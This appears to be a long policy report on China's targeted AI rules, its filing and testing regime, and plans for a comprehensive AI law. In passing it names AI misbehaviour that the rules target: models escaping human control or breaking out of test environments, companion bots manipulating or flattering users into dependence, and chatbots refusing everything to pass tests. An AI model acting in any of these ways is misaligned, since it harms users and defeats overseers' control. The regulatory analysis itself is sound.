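# China's targeted AI rules and the proposals for a comprehensive AI law

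## How China makes AI rules and what frontier safety rules are

China regulates artificial intelligence (AI) through separate binding rules, each covering one technology or service. Lawyers sometimes call these targeted rules "vertical measures". The first, on recommendation algorithms, took effect in March 2022. The government has since added rules on deep synthesis (software that generates or alters voices, faces and video), generative AI, the labelling of AI-generated content, and AI companions. On 4 November, Caixin reported in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) that China still had no single national law devoted to AI.

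That leaves open which rules would contain duties on frontier developers, the companies and institutes that train the most capable general-purpose models. These duties would keep the models from helping with weapons or major cyberattacks, or from escaping human control. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the same risks that researchers at the American developer Anthropic warn about. Imposing such duties would require a legal instrument, and China has several kinds.

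### The levels of legislation

The National People's Congress's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets out who makes each kind of legislation and which kind prevails in a conflict. The law does not cover standards and policy documents, though they matter a good deal in practice.

| Level | Who makes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress (NPC) or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law |
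| Administrative regulation | State Council, China's cabinet | Regulations implementing the Copyright Law |
| Departmental rule | Ministries and other central agencies | Interim measures on generative AI (2023) |
| Local regulation | Provincial and city people's congresses | Chengdu's legislation on community governance |
| Standard | Technical committees | Mandatory standard on labelling AI content (2025) |
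| Policy document | Communist Party or State Council | AI Plus Action Plan (2025) |

Some matters, including crimes, limits on personal freedom and the basic civil system, can be regulated only by law. National laws contain few provisions on AI. The Standing Committee's October 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law brought AI into national law for the first time, according to IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* (2025). The new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI innovation while strengthening ethics, risk prevention and security supervision. It sets no detailed compliance obligations, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. Laws on other subjects can also include AI provisions. For example, the pending revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law has a chapter on autonomous vehicles.

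Most of the targeted rules are departmental rules. A ministry can issue one on its own authority, but the rule must implement a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order, and without such a basis it cannot add to anyone's obligations. All departmental rules rank equally, below laws and administrative regulations. When a subject falls under two or more ministries, they must issue a rule jointly or ask the State Council for an administrative regulation. This is probably why several agencies so often sign the same AI rule.

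Provinces may legislate on many subjects that national law does not yet cover, but a local provision loses its force if it conflicts with a later national law or administrative regulation. The central government often uses the provinces to test policies. In the 2024 talk *AI Policy in China*, Ng, a researcher at the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, counted six provincial-level jurisdictions with policies on large models or artificial general intelligence. Those policies mainly promote development, with some provisions on ethics and safety testing.

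Most standards are formally voluntary, but they can act as requirements in practice when a regulator relies on them. Before a company offers a generative AI service to the public, it must assess the service's safety and register it with the internet regulator, a step known as filing. Ng found that these self-assessments largely followed a technical document from a standards committee, so the document shaped what companies did to launch their services even though it had no legal force of its own.

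Policy documents direct officials more than companies. In its recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, quoted in China Services Info's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law highlighting safe AI development*, the Communist Party tells the government to strengthen AI governance and refine the relevant laws, standards and ethical codes. This instruction places no obligations on developers, but it gives ministries a reason to start drafting rules.

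### From a plan to a law

A law normally begins as an entry on a legislative plan, an official list of bills to prepare or review in a given period. The Standing Committee has five-year and annual plans, which its staff draft and its leadership, the Council of Chairpersons, approves. Since 2023 the planners have had to give priority to "key, emerging, and foreign-related fields", and NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023), an analysis from a website that tracks the legislature, counts AI as an emerging field. The State Council also has an annual plan, which must fit with the legislature's. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) lists comprehensive AI legislation among the items the State Council wants to speed up. A place on a plan does not guarantee that a bill will advance quickly. AI legislation appeared in the NPC's work plans for both 2025 and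 2026, but the government has published no official draft.

Ministries do much of the drafting. The State Council's legislative office organises the drafting of important laws about public administration. For a law "of a comprehensive or fundamental nature", an NPC committee or the Standing Committee's staff may take charge instead. An AI law could fit either description, so it is not obvious who would lead the drafting.

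Drafters may also invite outside experts or commission a text from them. Academics often write one uninvited and publish it as a scholars' draft, an unofficial bill with no legal force. The influence of these drafts varies. Webster and Zhou, in *Forum*, a 2023 collection of commentary on one such AI draft, recall that a government office asked a team of scholars to work on personal data, and the team produced a draft in 2005. The project then stalled for years, and little of that text survives in the Personal Information Protection Law that took effect in 2021.

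Once the State Council, an NPC committee or another entitled sponsor submits a bill, the Council of Chairpersons decides whether to put it on the agenda. The Standing Committee then usually considers it at three separate sessions:

- At the first, the sponsor explains the bill and members discuss it in groups.
- At the second, the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee reports on its revisions and on the main points at issue.
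- At the third, that committee reports the results of its review, and members discuss a revised draft before the vote.

The legislature normally publishes the draft between sessions for at least 30 days of public comment. A majority of the Standing Committee's full membership must approve the law, and the president then signs it. According to NPC Observer, three readings usually take six to fourteen months. Two readings are enough if the parties broadly agree. One is enough in an emergency, or if the parties agree on a narrow bill or an amendment.

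A new law can pass even faster. A draft law against cross-border corruption had its first reading in late August 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The Standing Committee adopted it less than eleven weeks later, on 6 November, at its next session, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The slow part of Chinese lawmaking, at least for a contested subject, comes before the first reading, and the AI law has been at that stage since 2023. In March 2026 the Standing Committee's chairman, Zhao Leji, listed the corruption law among the bills to formulate that year but promised only more research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions for 2026* (2026).

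Bills can also stall after submission. If disagreement keeps a bill off the agenda for two years, the Council of Chairpersons may end deliberation on it. A proposal to drop a licence for inspecting boilers, elevators and similar equipment expired in 2017 because many lawmakers thought the change was unsafe.

Administrative regulations and departmental rules take fewer steps to make than laws. For an administrative regulation, a ministry or the State Council's legislative office writes a draft, normally publishes it for comment, and sends it to the State Council for approval and the premier's signature. Revised procedures in force since 1 July 2026 call for faster handling of regulations that are urgent, narrow and free of major disputes, according to Xinhua's *China modifies procedures for formulation of administrative regulations* (2026). A regulation on frontier models could plausibly be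 urgent and narrow, but avoiding major disputes looks harder because many ministries have a stake. A departmental rule needs only a decision at a ministerial meeting and the signature of the department's head.

A law can also instruct a state body to write supporting regulations. The body then has one year from the law's effective date to do so, unless the law sets another deadline. If it misses the deadline, it must explain why to the Standing Committee, which is a fairly mild sanction.

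### The bodies with a stake in AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, leads most of the targeted rules and runs the filing system. In practice, filing works as an approval process for public generative AI. The CAC's main concerns so far have been social stability and data security.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) wants AI used throughout Chinese industry and exerts much of its influence through standards. Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) reports that count from a press conference where MIIT vice minister Xin Guobin spoke and the ministry also described work on ethics review in several cities. The Ministry of Science and Technology gets involved earlier, at the research stage. In 2023 it issued ethics review measures jointly with MIIT and other agencies, and a 2025 draft from the same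 group would require review of AI research that may affect health, safety or public order.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, focuses mainly on growth but now publicly supports legislation. In July 2026 its spokesman Jiang Yi promised to speed up work on the AI law as part of balancing development and safety, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes AI safety standards and frameworks, including the document on which the self-assessments are based.

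In the legislature, the Standing Committee passes most laws. The professional staff of its Legislative Affairs Commission draft legislative plans and check lower-level legislation against the constitution and national laws. Wang Hongyu, a division chief in the commission's research office, set out his views on AI legislation in an article in spring 2026. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) read the article as a sign of new priorities but broad continuity with earlier thinking.

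These remits overlap. Mingli Shi, a contributor to the collection from Webster and Zhou, describes the result with a Chinese idiom, "nine dragons governing water", meaning that many agencies claim authority over the same subject. Shi's example is privacy, where supervision remained fragmented even after a national law gave the CAC a coordinating role. An AI law that names a lead regulator would not automatically end this fragmentation.

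### What frontier safety rules contain

Frontier safety rules are duties whose purpose is to prevent catastrophic harm from the most capable models. They usually combine five parts:

- Capability evaluation, or testing what a model can do. A developer might have to measure how much a model helps a novice make a biological weapon. Ng suggests that Chinese regulators could add this very test to the existing self-assessments.
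- Risk thresholds, which fix in advance the test result that triggers action. For example, a developer may not release a model that can attack a power grid unaided until it has added specified protections.
- Safeguards, the protections themselves, such as securing a model's weights (the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model) against theft.
- Incident reporting. If a model breaks out of its test environment, the developer tells the regulator within a set number of days.
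- Outside checks by people who do not answer to the developer. A 2023 scholars' draft from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would have made providers of foundation models, the general-purpose models beneath many applications, set up an oversight body composed mainly of outsiders.

Sina's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对，共研安全治理标准* (2026) reports that the NDRC official Wang Ruomeng pointed to several AI safety incidents around the world that year and called for countries to cooperate on vulnerability notices, risk warnings and emergency response. Wang was describing international cooperation, and requiring Chinese developers to report their own incidents would be a separate step. The state-led benchmark that Chen describes in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model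 presents as fact) rather than catastrophe.

Two distinctions matter for fitting these parts into Chinese law, and the first is between size thresholds and risk thresholds. Two early drafts by scholars set special requirements for AI systems above a certain size. A size threshold determines which developers a rule covers. A statute could easily include one without a risk threshold, which determines what those developers must do when a test goes badly.

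The other is timing, because evaluation, weight security and incident reporting all matter before a model is released to the public, whereas the 2023 generative AI measures exempt research, development and internal use. Stricter filing would therefore catch a dangerous model before its public release but could miss one that a company trains and uses only in-house.

### Three positions

Chinese officials and scholars have argued for broadly three ways forward. One is to continue with targeted rules, which for frontier developers would mean extending the filing system or writing a new departmental rule for the most capable models. Another is to pass a comprehensive AI law, a single statute across sectors with detailed duties, a regulator and penalties. The remaining option is a short basic law, which would set principles and categories and leave the detailed duties to later regulations and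 rules. ("Basic law" has a different meaning in China's constitution, where it covers the NPC's most important statutes, such as those on crime and civil matters.)

The positions overlap. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Dai Xin of Peking University, interviewed in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), favour sector rules now and a comprehensive law once conditions allow, so for them the disagreement is largely about timing. In November 2026 the NDRC promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation, but that phrase could describe either a long statute or a short one.

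## What the targeted rules require, from algorithms to AI companions

All three positions start from five rules that already bind companies. The CAC and other ministries have issued these rules since the end of 2021, each drawing on the earlier ones. Extending the targeted rules to frontier developers would mean building on these five. A statute would have to absorb them, replace them or leave them in force.

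| Rule | In force | Trigger | Who has duties | Penalties in the rule itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommendation | 1 March 2022 | Using recommendation algorithms in an internet information service | Service providers | Warning, correction order, suspension of updates, fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| Deep synthesis | 10 January 2023 | Using deep synthesis in an internet information service | Providers, their technology suppliers, app stores, users | None of its own; refers to other laws |
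| Generative AI | 15 August 2023 | Offering generated content to the public in mainland China | Service providers, including those that offer access through an API | Warning, correction order, suspension of service |
| Labelling of AI content | 1 September 2025 | Generating or spreading AI content online | AI services, platforms, app stores, users | None of its own; refers to other laws and rules |
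| AI companions | 15 July 2026 | Simulating a personality for continuous emotional interaction | Service providers, app stores | Warning, order to stop the service, fine of 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

The fines are tiny for a large technology company, since 10,000 yuan is about $1,400 and 200,000 yuan about $28,000. Ministries have little room to set higher ones, because in 2021 the State Council capped new fines in departmental rules at 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan for violations that harm life, health or financial security. Breaking a targeted rule can also mean breaking a national law with much larger fines. A serious violation of the Personal Information Protection Law carries a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. But for most AI companies the bigger threat is probably losing access to the market, which regulators control through filing.

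### Recommendation algorithms

Article 2 of the *Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services* (2021) covers algorithms that personalise content, rank it, filter search results or make scheduling decisions, such as which courier gets an order, as well as algorithms that generate or synthesise content. ChatGPT came out almost a year later. Because the provisions already covered generation, the CAC could direct companies to an existing filing system when it wrote rules for generative AI.

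Providers must set up internal systems for reviewing their algorithms, protecting data and handling emergencies (Article 7). They may not design models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending (Article 8). They must tell users that an algorithm is selecting content for them, explain roughly how it works (Article 16) and let them switch personalisation off (Article 17). Articles 18 to 21 add protections for minors, older people, platform workers and consumers. For example, a delivery company must respect couriers' rights to pay and rest when it designs the algorithms that assign orders and set working hours.

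Four agencies share responsibility for enforcing these rules. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) note in their annotated English translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, that the draft had given this role to the CAC alone.

The later rules rely most on the duty to file. Article 24 applies it only to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity", a phrase the CAC took from its 2018 provisions on security assessments. The law firm Guantao quotes the 2018 definition in *企业如何正确认识算法备案?*, a guide for companies. It covers services that offer forums, blogs, chat rooms, messaging groups, public accounts, short video, livestreaming, information sharing or mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one), as well as any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or can mobilise people to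 do something specific.

A one-on-one chatbot does not obviously fit this definition, since its users are not talking to one another. But Guantao advises companies to read the phrase broadly and assume that any information service for the public may qualify. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026), a comparison of the Chinese and British registers, finds that in practice filing applies to all public-facing AI services in China, including chatbots, image generators and APIs open to users.

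The filing requirement depends on a system's reach and has little to do with its capability, so even a start-up's modest public chatbot has to file.

A company that meets the trigger must also carry out a security assessment (Article 27) and display its filing number on its website or app (Article 26). The penalty clause, available in English from the regulation database Digital Policy Alert, covers violations of ten articles, including those on filing, addiction and switching off personalisation. Where no higher law sets a penalty, regulators begin with a warning, public criticism or a deadline for correction. They suspend the company's information updates and impose a fine only if it refuses to comply or the case is serious. A company can lose a filing it obtained with false materials (Article 33).

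### Deep synthesis

The *Provisions on the Management of Deep Synthesis in Internet Information Services* (2022) apply to services that use deep learning, virtual reality or similar techniques to produce text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. Article 19 requires companies to file in the same register as the algorithm rule, under the same conditions.

The main change is that the duties extend further along the supply chain. "Technical supporters", which supply the technology behind someone else's deep synthesis service, must also file, even if they never deal with the public directly. This could matter for frontier developers, some of which sell access to their models mainly to other companies. App stores must check that the apps they list have completed their security assessment and filing (Article 13), so a company that ignores the regulator may be unable to distribute its app.

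Providers must verify users' identities (Article 9) and screen both inputs and outputs (Article 10). If a tool edits a person's face or voice, the provider must prompt the user to get that person's separate consent (Article 14). Such tools also need a security assessment, as do tools that could affect national security or the public interest by generating other sensitive content (Article 15).

The deep synthesis rule also expanded on the algorithm rule, which had already required platforms to label synthetic content they found unmarked. Providers must embed a technical mark in everything their service produces (Article 16) and add a visible label where the content could mislead people, as with cloned voices, swapped faces or text that imitates a human writer (Article 17). Nobody may remove or hide these marks (Article 18).

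Article 22 refers to existing laws and administrative regulations for penalties and calls for heavier punishment where the consequences are serious. Regulators that see a significant security risk can make a provider or its supplier suspend updates or new user registrations (Article 21).

### Generative AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023), which six other agencies co-signed, are the rule closest to frontier models. Their main duties are:

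- **Content (Article 4).** Providers and users must uphold "core socialist values" and may not generate content that incites subversion, endangers national security or promotes terrorism, among other things. Providers must also take steps against discrimination and try to make output more accurate.
- **Training data (Article 7).** Data and base models must come from lawful sources. Training must respect intellectual property, and using personal information requires consent or another legal basis.
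- **Responsibility for output (Article 9).** The provider answers for generated content as its producer.
- **Unlawful output (Article 14).** A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and spreading it, correct the problem (by further training, for example) and report to the regulator.
- **Inspections (Article 19).** On request, a provider must explain where its training data came from, how much it used, how people annotated it and how the algorithm works.

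Article 14 requires a kind of incident reporting, but only for illegal content. A model that broke out of a test environment without producing illegal content would not obviously count. The inspection power looks more useful for frontier safety, since a regulator could use it to learn quite a lot about how a company built its model.

Both duties apply only to companies that the measures cover. In the official Chinese text, Article 2 covers services that provide generated text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. It excludes companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering such a service to the public.

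In-house use therefore falls outside the measures, however capable the model. On a plain reading, supplying a model to a bank for the bank's internal use does too. The measures apply once someone offers a service to the public, and under Article 22 a company that provides its service through an API counts as a provider. Leading Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, which is harder to classify because the measures regulate services and have no provision on releasing weights as such.

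Article 17 again uses the filing system, requiring services that meet the public opinion trigger to do a security assessment and file under the 2022 procedure. Article 12 refers to the deep synthesis rule for labels on images and video. The penalty clause, Article 21, relies first on existing laws. Where those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can warn a provider, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service, but the measures contain no fine of their own.

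### Taking a chatbot through filing

A company that has trained its own model and wants to offer the public a chatbot will go through two procedures, both called *bei'an* in Chinese.

The first is algorithm filing, which is done entirely online. Guangzhou's guide for companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists four main documents: a letter of commitment, a description of how the company manages algorithm security, a self-assessment report, and the text that the CAC will publish. According to Pi and colleagues, the CAC provides a different self-assessment template for each of seven types of algorithm. Templates for recommendation and ranking algorithms focus on bias, manipulation and user autonomy, while those for generative AI focus on national security, misinformation and harmful output.

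The second, model filing, is much more demanding. The company applies to the CAC's provincial office, which passes the application to the national CAC. According to Pi and colleagues, the company attaches its user service agreement, its data annotation rules, a list of blocked keywords and the question sets it used for testing. Local officials then consult with the company and test the model, often over several rounds.

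A company that only calls another firm's filed model, for example through an API, can register with the local CAC office instead of going through the second procedure. Registration is quicker and involves no substantive approval.

The company can do the security assessment itself or hire a specialist. Until late 2025, the reference was TC260-003, the standards committee's technical document, which Ng found most self-assessments followed. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced that document on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks the standard as voluntary, but Pi and colleagues describe it as the de facto benchmark for model filing.

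TC260-003 sorts the dangers into 31 risks in five categories. Eight concern violations of core socialist values, such as inciting subversion or spreading obscenity. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as stealing trade secrets, and seven are infringements of other people's rights, including privacy. The last two, inaccuracy and unreliability, apply to services with special safety needs, such as medical advice. The document turns this list into numerical tests, which the national standard carried over largely unchanged:

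| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, screened by keywords or classifiers | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
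| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The company writes the question banks itself. The bank of 2,000 must include at least 50 questions on each of the eight risks to core socialist values and each of the nine forms of discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the other 14 risks. The assessor checks the answers in three ways (human reviewers, keywords and a classifier), and the model must reach 90% on each. The final test is meant to stop companies from passing by making the chatbot refuse everything. Its questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and culture, and gender, age and health, and the model may refuse no more than 15 out of 300.

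A chatbot can therefore give 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and still pass. That seems tolerable for ordinary content moderation, since the provider can also filter output after launch. A similar pass mark would be nearly useless for catastrophic risks, where one helpful answer to the wrong person might be enough to cause a disaster. Adapting the assessment for frontier safety would require new kinds of tests as well as new questions.

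The provincial office can send the company back to fix problems, but the national CAC makes the final decision. If it accepts the application, it issues a filing number and publishes the service's name. The company must then report changes to its filed information within ten working days.

The rules provide much less detail about refusal. For algorithm filing, the 2022 provisions give the regulator 30 working days to register a complete application or explain why it will not (Article 25). The generative AI measures have no deadline, grounds for refusal or appeal procedure of their own. Because officials and companies go back and forth, a refusal is probably just another request for corrections in most cases. The company cannot launch until it satisfies the regulator. According to Pi and colleagues, a company that fails to complete filing may be fined and forced to remove its product, and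 in extreme cases the people responsible may face criminal liability.

This approval system goes well beyond the text of the rules. Article 24 of the 2022 provisions has companies file within ten working days *after* they start providing a service, which makes filing a notification rather than a request for approval. Pi and colleagues note that the in-person consultation and testing in model filing has no explicit legal basis. The CAC could start asking about the dangerous capabilities of frontier models now without amending the rules, but a company that objected could reasonably argue that no rule obliged it to answer.

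Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify such detailed filings. Outsiders can do little to check them, because the CAC publishes only basic facts about each filing, in batches of Word documents without a search function.

### Labels on AI content

Once the chatbot is running, its output falls under the *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). The CAC and three other agencies issued them as a notice, which ranks below a departmental rule, together with a mandatory technical standard. The measures apply to companies already covered by the three earlier rules and mostly spell out labelling duties from the deep synthesis provisions.

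Article 4 requires labels that people can see or hear. Text needs a notice at its beginning, end or another suitable point, audio needs a spoken or rhythmic cue, and video needs a label on its opening frame and near the player. If users can download a file, the file must contain the label too. Article 5 requires a hidden label, in which the provider records in the file's metadata that AI generated the content and which company produced it, along with a reference number.

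Platforms that spread content must check for these marks (Article 6). If the metadata identifies a video as AI-generated, the platform tells viewers. If the metadata doesn't but the uploader declares the video synthetic, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither metadata nor a declaration but the platform detects signs of AI generation, it labels the video as suspected AI-generated content. Users must declare AI content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously delete, forge or hide a label (Article 10).

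One large exception allows a provider to give a user content without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling, and the provider keeps a record for at least six months (Article 9). Companies must also submit materials on labelling when they file an algorithm or undergo a security assessment (Article 12). The relevant regulators handle violations under existing laws and rules (Article 13).

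### AI companions

A fifth rule may apply if the company gives its chatbot a name, a personality and a memory of the user's troubles. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* (2026) cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuous emotional interaction to the public. Customer service bots, work assistants and tutoring tools are exempt unless they provide that kind of interaction (Article 2). Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that this makes the rule much narrower than the one on generative AI. The boundary could still be hard to draw, since many people use general-purpose chatbots for comfort.

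The rule on AI companions strengthens the algorithm rule's ban on addictive design. Providers may not flatter users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer, or manipulate them psychologically into unreasonable decisions (Article 8). They also may not make replacing human contact a goal of the service (Article 10). They must remind users of their usage time after every two hours of continuous use (Article 18) and let them leave without the companion trying to keep them talking (Article 19). Providers generally need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from conversations (Article 16).

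Children get the strictest protection. Article 14 bans virtual partners, virtual relatives and similar intimate relationships for minors. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other companion service, and providers must identify underage users and switch them to a special mode. Article 13 requires providers to intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact when a user of any age clearly shows signs of suicide or self-harm. According to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), from Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, the draft would have required a human to take over in these situations, but the final text requires only necessary assistance.

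The rule's approach to assessment is the part most relevant to frontier models. Under Article 22, a provider must assess safety and send a report to the provincial CAC office when it:

- launches a companion service or adds related functions;
- makes a major change to the service by using new technology;
- reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users; or
- faces a risk that could affect national security or the public interest.

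Regulators can also demand an assessment at any time. The reports must cover, among other things, training data, how the provider handles users in crisis, and its progress on fixing known problems (Article 23). Provincial officials review the reports every year and may inspect the provider on site (Article 27). If a provider discovers a major safety risk, it must restrict functions or stop the service (Article 24).

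A rule for frontier models could copy much of Article 22's list of points at which a developer must reassess its model, with computing power or test scores replacing user numbers. The first trigger, public launch, would have to come earlier to cover internal use.

Article 26 requires companion providers to use the 2022 algorithm filing system and adds an annual check of their documents. Article 25 requires app stores to check assessments and filings, much as the deep synthesis rule does. The penalties also follow the earlier rules, with warnings first and punishment later. A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be ordered to stop the service and fined up to 100,000 yuan. If the violation harms someone's life or health, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan (Article 30).

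### Filing numbers and enforcement

The registers have grown quickly. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 filed algorithms from 3,787 organisations as of November 2025. About two-thirds belonged to generative AI services, and another fifth to companies supplying generative technology to others. Three-quarters of the organisations had filed only one algorithm, while Tencent had filed the most, with 33, and ByteDance had filed 23. DeepSeek had filed two, the first appearing in June 2024, seven months before the launch that made the company famous. Some local governments pay companies to file. Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan per filed algorithm, ten times the maximum fine for failing to file.

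The CAC counts generative AI services separately. By the end of October 2026, it had accepted 1,245 filings, and local offices had registered another 955 applications that use a filed model, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Two months earlier, the totals were 1,112 and 731, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). New filings rose only slightly between the two periods, from 124 to 133, while new registrations rose from 133 to 224. Much of the growth now seems to come from companies that build on other firms' models. If so, a duty on the relatively few companies that file their own models would indirectly affect a large share of the market.

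Only one of the 133 new filings was for a companion service, although the companion rule had been in force since July. It is too early to tell whether providers are slow to comply, have left the market or had already filed under the general heading.

The CAC enforces the rules partly through campaigns. In April 2026 it began one against the misuse of AI. The first phase targeted unfiled models, weak safety filters, data poisoning (planting bad material in training data) and missing labels. By early July regulators had acted against 26,000 accounts and more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). They had also removed over 6 million pieces of content, 1,300 AI-related goods and nine open-source datasets.

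The campaign's total of 14,000 is several times the number of generative AI services and applications that had filed or registered. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the total includes ordinary websites and individual agents, and the CAC has not broken it down by type of violation. Still, much activity appears to take place outside the filing system, mostly in small products that have little to do with frontier models.

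Companies did some of the work themselves. Huawei began checking filing and labels in its app store, and DeepSeek added anomaly detection to its data collection to catch poisoned samples. MiniMax, another model developer, blocked attempts to write viruses and phishing software, one of the few measures in the CAC's account that overlaps with frontier safety.

The second phase targeted false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that regulators had dealt with another 2,400 websites and apps and 49,000 accounts by early September. The published examples included accounts that swapped faces and voices to impersonate public figures, and platforms whose AI agents produced sexually explicit dialogue. Neither of the CAC's progress reports mentions a fine.

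## The AI law on official legislative plans, 2023 to 2026

While the CAC was writing and enforcing the targeted rules, the State Council and the NPC Standing Committee were also planning a broader AI law. More than three years after the project first appeared on a plan, the government has still published no official draft. What is public is mostly a series of short phrases in the two bodies' plans, translated here from the Chinese:

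| Plan | Wording on AI | Place in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| State Council, 2023 | "draft Artificial Intelligence Law" | Preparatory list |
| Standing Committee, five-year plan (September 2023) | "healthy development of artificial intelligence" | General paragraph after the top-priority bills |
| State Council, 2024 | "draft Artificial Intelligence Law" | Preparatory list |
| Standing Committee, 2024 | "healthy development of artificial intelligence" | Preparatory category, as a subject |
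| State Council, 2025 | Legislative work on AI's healthy development | No bill on either list |
| Standing Committee, 2025 | Same as 2024 | Same as 2024 |
| State Council, 2026 | "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence" | Preface; no bill on either list |
| Standing Committee, 2026 | Same as 2024 | Same as 2024 |

### The State Council's plans

The State Council put an AI law on its legislative plan in 2023, about six months after ChatGPT launched. Caixin's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023) described it as part of an effort to regulate AI-generated content while promoting innovation.

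The State Council's list of projects, *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), has two groups of bills. The first contains 17 bills that the State Council intended to submit to the Standing Committee that year, each listed with the ministry or agency drafting it. The AI law is in the second group, labelled 预备提请 ("prepare to submit"), along with more than 30 other bills, and has no drafter listed. The State Council listed the draft as a preparatory project again in May 2024, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs (2024).

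A year later, the State Council dropped the AI bill from its plan. Its *《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2025) lists 16 bills for submission and 25 in preparation, none of which is an AI law. The State Council kept only a general commitment to legislative work on AI's healthy development. The Communist Party's Central Committee had approved the plan, according to a summary of the State Council's *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025), so the change was probably more than clerical.

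A bill dropped from the list can return. A law on pharmacists was on the 2023 list, missing in 2025 and back under its own name in 2026. The State Council referred to AI legislation more vaguely, pledging in the preface to the plan it released on 11 May 2026 to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence". The full translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) shows 14 bills for submission and 28 in preparation, again with no AI law among them.

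The 2026 plan has no AI regulation among its 24 main projects for administrative regulations either. The closest project is a revision of the measures on internet information services, which the CAC, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security are drafting. A catch-all clause allows for other urgently needed legislation, on national security for example, so the State Council could submit an AI bill without listing it first.

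In the same sentence of the preface, the State Council also says it wants better legislation on data, computing power, algorithms, intellectual property, network security, supply-chain security and important applications of AI. It therefore plans to pursue a comprehensive law and narrower rules at the same time. Duties on frontier developers could go in either, and nothing in the plan indicates which.

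### The Standing Committee's plans

The Standing Committee has never named an AI law in its plans. Its five-year plan, which NPC Observer published in Chinese and English, contains 130 projects. The 79 in Category I are bills for which conditions are "relatively ripe", and the 51 in Category II need more work. Category III lists subjects that still need research. AI is not on any of the three lists, but a paragraph at the end of Category I includes it among subjects on which the Standing Committee may schedule bills "at the appropriate time" to carry out the Party leadership's decisions.

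The five-year plan mentions AI in the closing paragraph of Category I, but an AI bill is not one of the 79 ripe bills. Changhao Wei, who runs NPC Observer, summarises a legislative committee's report in *February 2025* (2025) and describes AI as a "research project" in the plan. That term would normally mean Category III, whose subjects include climate change and data ownership but not AI. AI's place in Category I is arguably better, since the closing paragraph ties AI to the Party's priorities.

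The Standing Committee's annual plans put AI in a "preparatory" category. The 2024 plan mentions the healthy development of AI at the end of a long sentence, alongside taxation and internet governance. The 2025 plan repeats almost the same sentence but replaces internet governance with "illegal online conduct", which the 2026 plan narrows further to online abuse. The wording on AI is identical in all three plans.

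Each year, delegates to the NPC submit proposals for legislation, and the legislature's committees ask the relevant ministries to respond. In 2023, one group of delegates proposed an AI law covering safety, ethics and privacy. According to Wei's *January 2024* (2024), the committee for education and science replied that State Council agencies were doing preliminary research, particularly on privacy and liability for harm. The committee hoped to see an AI law on an annual plan "when the conditions are ripe".

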